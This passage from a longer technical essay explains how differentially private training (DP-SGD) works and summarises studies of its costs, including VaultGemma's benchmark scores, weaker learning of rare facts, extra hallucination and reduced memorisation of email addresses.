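Nearly all such training uses an algorithm called DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent). Ordinary training works through the data in batches. It computes a gradient for each example, which is the direction in which to change the model's weights to predict that example better, and moves the weights a little way along the batch's average gradient. McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, describe a step of DP-SGD roughly as follows:

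1. Pick about B training examples at random.
2. Compute the gradient of each example separately.
3. Clip each gradient, which means shortening it to a fixed length C if it is longer.
4. Average the clipped gradients.
5. Add random noise to every coordinate of the average.
6. Update the weights with the result.

After clipping, no example can shift the average by more than C/B in one step, and the noise helps hide a shift of that size. The developer can calculate ε and δ from the amount of noise, the batch size, the number of steps and the size of the dataset.

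Clipping and noise both weaken a signal that only one example carries. A model that has learned nothing about a town predicts a historian's page about it badly, so the page tends to have a large gradient, and clipping removes more of that gradient. The noise is the same size however many pages support a fact, but a thousand similar gradients move the weights a thousand times as far as one.

Google trained VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion parameters, entirely with DP-SGD. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard et al., 2025) reports 100,000 training steps, each on about 518,000 sequences of text. The training data had 13 trillion tokens, so the model saw each sequence about four times. If every step is the same size, one sequence can push the weights by at most 4 times the clipping limit in total, while the noise in the same direction adds up to about 194 times the limit. It would take nearly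 50 sequences, all pushing as hard as clipping allows in exactly the same direction, to match that noise.

### Why unusual examples suffer more

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data*, analyse this mechanism in a small two-layer network. Each input has a signal shared by its whole class and a pattern of incidental details. The network can classify typical inputs by the shared signal, but it must have memorized similar details to classify atypical ones. They measure memorization by how closely the weights align with an example's details, and prove a lower bound on this alignment that grows over training. Clipping multiplies the bound's growth by a factor below one, and noise subtracts from the bound.

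Their bounds on test error suggest why error increases more for atypical inputs. The shared signal grows in proportion to the number of examples in the class, while the details grow only with the square root of that number. Noise also interferes with the shared signal along a single direction, but with the details along many. If other factors are equal, this makes the noise term about √d times as large for atypical inputs, where d is the number of input dimensions. Their synthetic data has 1,000 dimensions, so the factor is about 32.

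These are upper bounds, so a higher one for atypical inputs doesn't prove that the model makes more errors on them. Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy directly, testing MNIST and CIFAR-10 image classifiers on the most and least typical test images. Classifiers trained without differential privacy were almost equally accurate on both groups, but those trained with it (ε = 8) were clearly less accurate on the atypical images.

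Researchers had noticed the pattern years earlier. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, cut the number of training images of the digit 8 in MNIST from 5,851 to 500 and left the other digits alone. The table compares the 8 with the digit 2, which had its full share of images:

| Training | Accuracy on "2" | Accuracy on "8" |
|---|---|---|
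| Ordinary | 99% | 97% |
| DP-SGD, ε = 6.2 | 98% | 77% |

Clipping without noise gave 93% accuracy on the digit 8, so clipping caused about 4 points of the drop and adding noise caused the other 16. Early in ordinary training, the average gradient for the 8 was over four times as long as for the common digits, which is why clipping affected the 8 more. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found similar gaps for darker-skinned faces, tweets in African-American English and rarely photographed groups of species. Private and ordinary models both did well on reptiles, a fairly small class, so class size wasn't the only factor.

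Any weakened model might lose more on hard cases, even without a cap on influence, so a good control is an ordinary model that is no more accurate overall than the private one. One of the 2019 experiments came close to this. Private and ordinary models learned to predict the next word in Reddit posts, and all reached an accuracy of about 18%. The private models used a smaller vocabulary and did worse than the ordinary ones for users with moderately large vocabularies. They did much better for users with tiny vocabularies, whose posts consisted mostly of symbols that the researchers had replaced with a single placeholder. More of the private models' accuracy came from common words.

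### VaultGemma's scores

VaultGemma's guarantee (ε ≤ 2, δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰) protects individual sequences of 1,024 tokens. Sinha and colleagues compared the model with Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary Google model of the same size, and with GPT-2, a 1.5-billion-parameter OpenAI model from 2019. The last column, calculated from their scores, shows how much of Gemma 3's lead over random guessing VaultGemma fails to match.

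| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 | Lead over guessing lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIQA (social situations, 3 options) | 46% | 49% | – | 20% |
| ARC-E (school science, 4 options) | 52% | 71% | 51% | 42% |
| HellaSwag (sensible continuations, 4 options) | 39% | 61% | 48% | 61% |
| TriviaQA (facts, no options) | 11% | 40% | 6% | 72% |

The loss is greatest on TriviaQA, which tests factual knowledge, but it is nearly as large on HellaSwag, which tests common sense rather than obscure facts, after adjusting for guessing. Much of the gap is therefore a general loss of quality, not just of factual knowledge. Some of it may come from differences in design and training rather than privacy, since VaultGemma follows Gemma 2, and Gemma 3 uses a newer design and training recipe.

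Sinha and colleagues also tested whether VaultGemma recites its training data. They gave the model 50 tokens from each of about a million training passages and checked whether it continued with the next 50. It never did, even approximately, while every ordinary Gemma model they tested sometimes did. The test did not measure how well the models recall facts.

### Invented facts

*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the private models in its tests tended to invent facts, although a capped model could in principle output "I don't know" instead. The researchers gave models the titles of Wikipedia articles and asked them to write the text. Another model then split the text into separate claims and checked each against the real article. The table gives the percentage of correct claims.

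| Articles | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 2 2B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 43% | 52% | 49% | 28% |
| Science | 40% | 50% | 50% | 39% |
| Random older articles | 22% | 27% | 29% | 18% |

Gemma 2 2B trained on the same mix of data as VaultGemma but has about twice as many parameters. GPT-2 did about as well as VaultGemma on the science articles, even though they are all newer than GPT-2. These scores again reflect both knowledge of rare facts and general ability.

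A second experiment is cleaner because all the models started from GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned it on 355 Wikipedia articles about science and AI that were created after its training data ended, mixed with 20,000 other random Wikipedia articles. On AI topics, the share of correct claims rose from 33% to 38% with ordinary fine-tuning, but only to 34% with ε = 16, and it fell to 32% with ε = 8. These differences are small, and the one between ordinary training and ε = 16 was not statistically significant when the researchers averaged by topic. Private training seems to have prevented most or all of the learning. When given the title "AlphaEvolve", the name of an AI system for designing algorithms, both private models repeatedly described a shooter video game. The ordinary model was also wrong, describing software for generating molecules.

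One likely reason is that noise flattens a model's predictions, giving more wrong words some probability. Shifting probability towards facts that a model has learned well can reduce hallucination, but DP-SGD shifts it without favouring those facts.

Ramesh and colleagues then invented 30 facts, such as the capital of a fictional country, and trained GPT-2 on them for 15 passes, varying how often each fact appeared from 1 to 60 times per pass. They kept the clipping limit fixed and varied the noise. Without noise, the model learned a fact from one mention per pass. At ε = 1,311, which guarantees almost no privacy, it needed more, though the paper gives 30 mentions in one place and 7 in another. At ε = 30 it needed 60, and at ε = 13 or below it learned none of the facts. A version of GPT-2 that started from random weights learned only at ε = 1,311, and needed 30 mentions.

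The formal guarantee cannot explain this failure. At ε = 13, the bound ℓ ≥ ln(pM)/ε would allow a model to learn one of 10,000 equally likely answers from a single mention. The facts weren't rare either, since the whole dataset had only 580 examples per pass and a fact with 60 mentions made up a tenth of it. The noise must have damaged learning in general. Small datasets and batches cause this problem because the noise is spread over fewer examples. At ε = 6, the noise in each averaged gradient was about 13,000 times as large as VaultGemma's, relative to the clipping limit. The experiment therefore shows how badly DP-SGD can do on a small dataset, but its thresholds don't apply to pretraining.

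### Recalling an email address

Privacy researchers count a model completing somebody's email address as a leak, but for a user who wanted the address, it would be a correct answer about a rare case. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) inserted 800 email addresses and phone numbers into a fine-tuning dataset, each between 1 and 50 times. They fine-tuned four models in three ways: ordinarily, with clipping but no noise, and with full DP-SGD at ε = 5. They then gave the models the text before each address or number and checked whether they completed it.

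The table shows results for Meta's Llama 3.2 1B and VaultGemma on two tasks. One is sorting news stories into four topics, and the other is choosing which of three logical relations holds between two sentences.

| Model and fine-tuning | News | Logic | Recall, 10 copies | Recall, 20 copies | Recall, 50 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, ordinary | 90% | 79% | 64% | 95% | 100% |
| Llama, clipping only | 91% | 81% | 2% | 39% | 100% |
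| Llama, ε = 5 | 78% | 47% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| VaultGemma, ordinary | 89% | 54% | 0% | 6% | 46% |
| VaultGemma, clipping only | 89% | 64% | 0% | 0.3% | 45% |
| VaultGemma, ε = 5 | 48% | 32% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The Llama rows for ordinary fine-tuning and clipping only show the clearest sign here of a loss specific to rare cases. Clipping slightly improved both task scores but reduced recall after 10 copies from 64% to 2%. With 50 copies, the clipped model's recall was complete. Clipping doesn't always reduce recall, though. In Gemma 3 1B, it raised recall after 50 copies from 62% to 83%. Without noise, clipping also provides no formal guarantee.

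Adding noise lowered performance on every task. VaultGemma's score on the logic task fell to the level of guessing, so its failure to recall any addresses may be part of a general loss of ability.

Gemma 2 2B gives a better test. In a second set of runs, Noor and colleagues chose each model's training settings for its performance on the tasks. At ε = 8, Gemma 2 2B scored 87% on news and 80% on logic, compared with 93% and 87% without privacy. Its recall after 50 copies fell from 97.5% to zero. The loss of 6 or 7 points on common tasks is too small to explain that drop. The private and ordinary runs may have differed in other settings, but probably not enough to matter.

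The guarantee doesn't require such a large loss. Even with a billion equally likely addresses, the bound at ε = 8 would allow a model to recall half of them after training on three copies of each. DP-SGD loses far more rare knowledge in these experiments than the theorems require of any private learner, so better methods may be possible.

### Whether scale closes the gap

Defenders of private training reply that the gap will narrow with scale, and that facts with many mentions will survive. There is good evidence that careful planning helps. McKenna and colleagues trained language models with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters at 18 levels of noise, and used the results to predict the best combination of model size, batch size and number of steps. Their settings needed 5 to 100 times less computation than baseline settings to reach the same performance. Sinha and colleagues used a modified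 version of this method to predict VaultGemma's final training loss to within 1%.

McKenna and colleagues found that the best private model for a given amount of computation is typically at least ten times smaller than the best ordinary one. More computation sometimes brings almost no improvement unless the developer also has more data or accepts a larger ε. Their predictions are also only for average loss, which can be a poor guide to factual knowledge. In Ramesh and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment on science topics, private models often predicted text better on average than the ordinary model but got fewer facts right.

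A larger dataset can't make singletons learnable while ε stays the same, because the minimum number of mentions a model needs doesn't depend on the size of the dataset. At VaultGemma's ε of 2, a model needs at least five mentions to pick the right name from 10,000 equally likely ones 90% of the time. *Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit* (Mehrotra, Yu and colleagues, 2026) similarly proves, in an abstract model of text generation, that for some collections of k possible languages a private generator needs on the order of k/ε examples, while an ordinary one needs only one. More data could bring the number of mentions needed in practice closer to five and supply more mentions of well-known facts, but it would not help with the town unless somebody else wrote about it.

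VaultGemma seems to have missed many facts that had plenty of mentions. It scored 11% on TriviaQA, against 40% for Gemma 3, and Gemma 3 probably learned few of its answers from singletons, because ordinary models of this size already seem to need dozens or hundreds of mentions to answer a plain question reliably. VaultGemma did learn some facts, since it answers some trivia questions and knows more than GPT-2 about AI systems that appeared after 2019. None of these studies sorts its answers by number of mentions, so the number it needs to learn a fact could be in the dozens or in the thousands.

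### What the guarantee protects

VaultGemma caps the influence of each sequence, and all of its losses come from that cap. The historian's writing may appear in more than one sequence, even if she wrote only one page. Google's training pipeline could split a document across several sequences, and it repeated some documents up to seven times, though most were repeated fewer than three times. The guarantee treats each copy as a separate unit.

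Suppose her page fits in one sequence and the model would otherwise give the name on it with a probability of 0.01%. Leaving δ aside, one copy can raise this to at most 0.07% and two copies to 0.5%. With seven copies, the factor is e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million, so the guarantee sets no limit on the probability, and it sets none for someone who publishes fifty pages either. The noise might still keep fifty pages from having much effect in practice, but Sinha and colleagues didn't test VaultGemma with planted claims.

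A cap also covers only the training stage where the developer applies it. Many developers use DP-SGD only for fine-tuning, which takes much less compute than using it for pretraining. Sinha and colleagues warn that this leaves the pretraining data unprotected, and Ramesh and colleagues' results support this. They found that private and ordinary fine-tuning made no significant difference to what GPT-J wrote about subjects from its pretraining data. If a model learned a false founder's name in pretraining, private fine-tuning won't remove it. Private pretraining doesn't cap later stages either. In Noor and colleagues' second set of runs, the privately pretrained VaultGemma recalled 96% of the addresses that appeared ten times in ordinary fine-tuning.

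A developer who knows who wrote what can protect whole contributors instead of individual posts. In the Reddit experiment, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov combined each user's posts into one update and clipped that, so a user with 500 posts had the same limit as one with 150. This is the right unit for preventing steering, but it requires much more noise. There were 80,000 users with an average of 247 posts each. In the formula that Zhang and colleagues use, the noise needed for a given ε is inversely proportional to the number of protected units, so protecting users instead of posts would take about 247 times as much noise, other things being equal. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov accepted a larger ε in this experiment than in their others. The cap also applies to accounts, so someone who posts under ten names gets ten times the limit.
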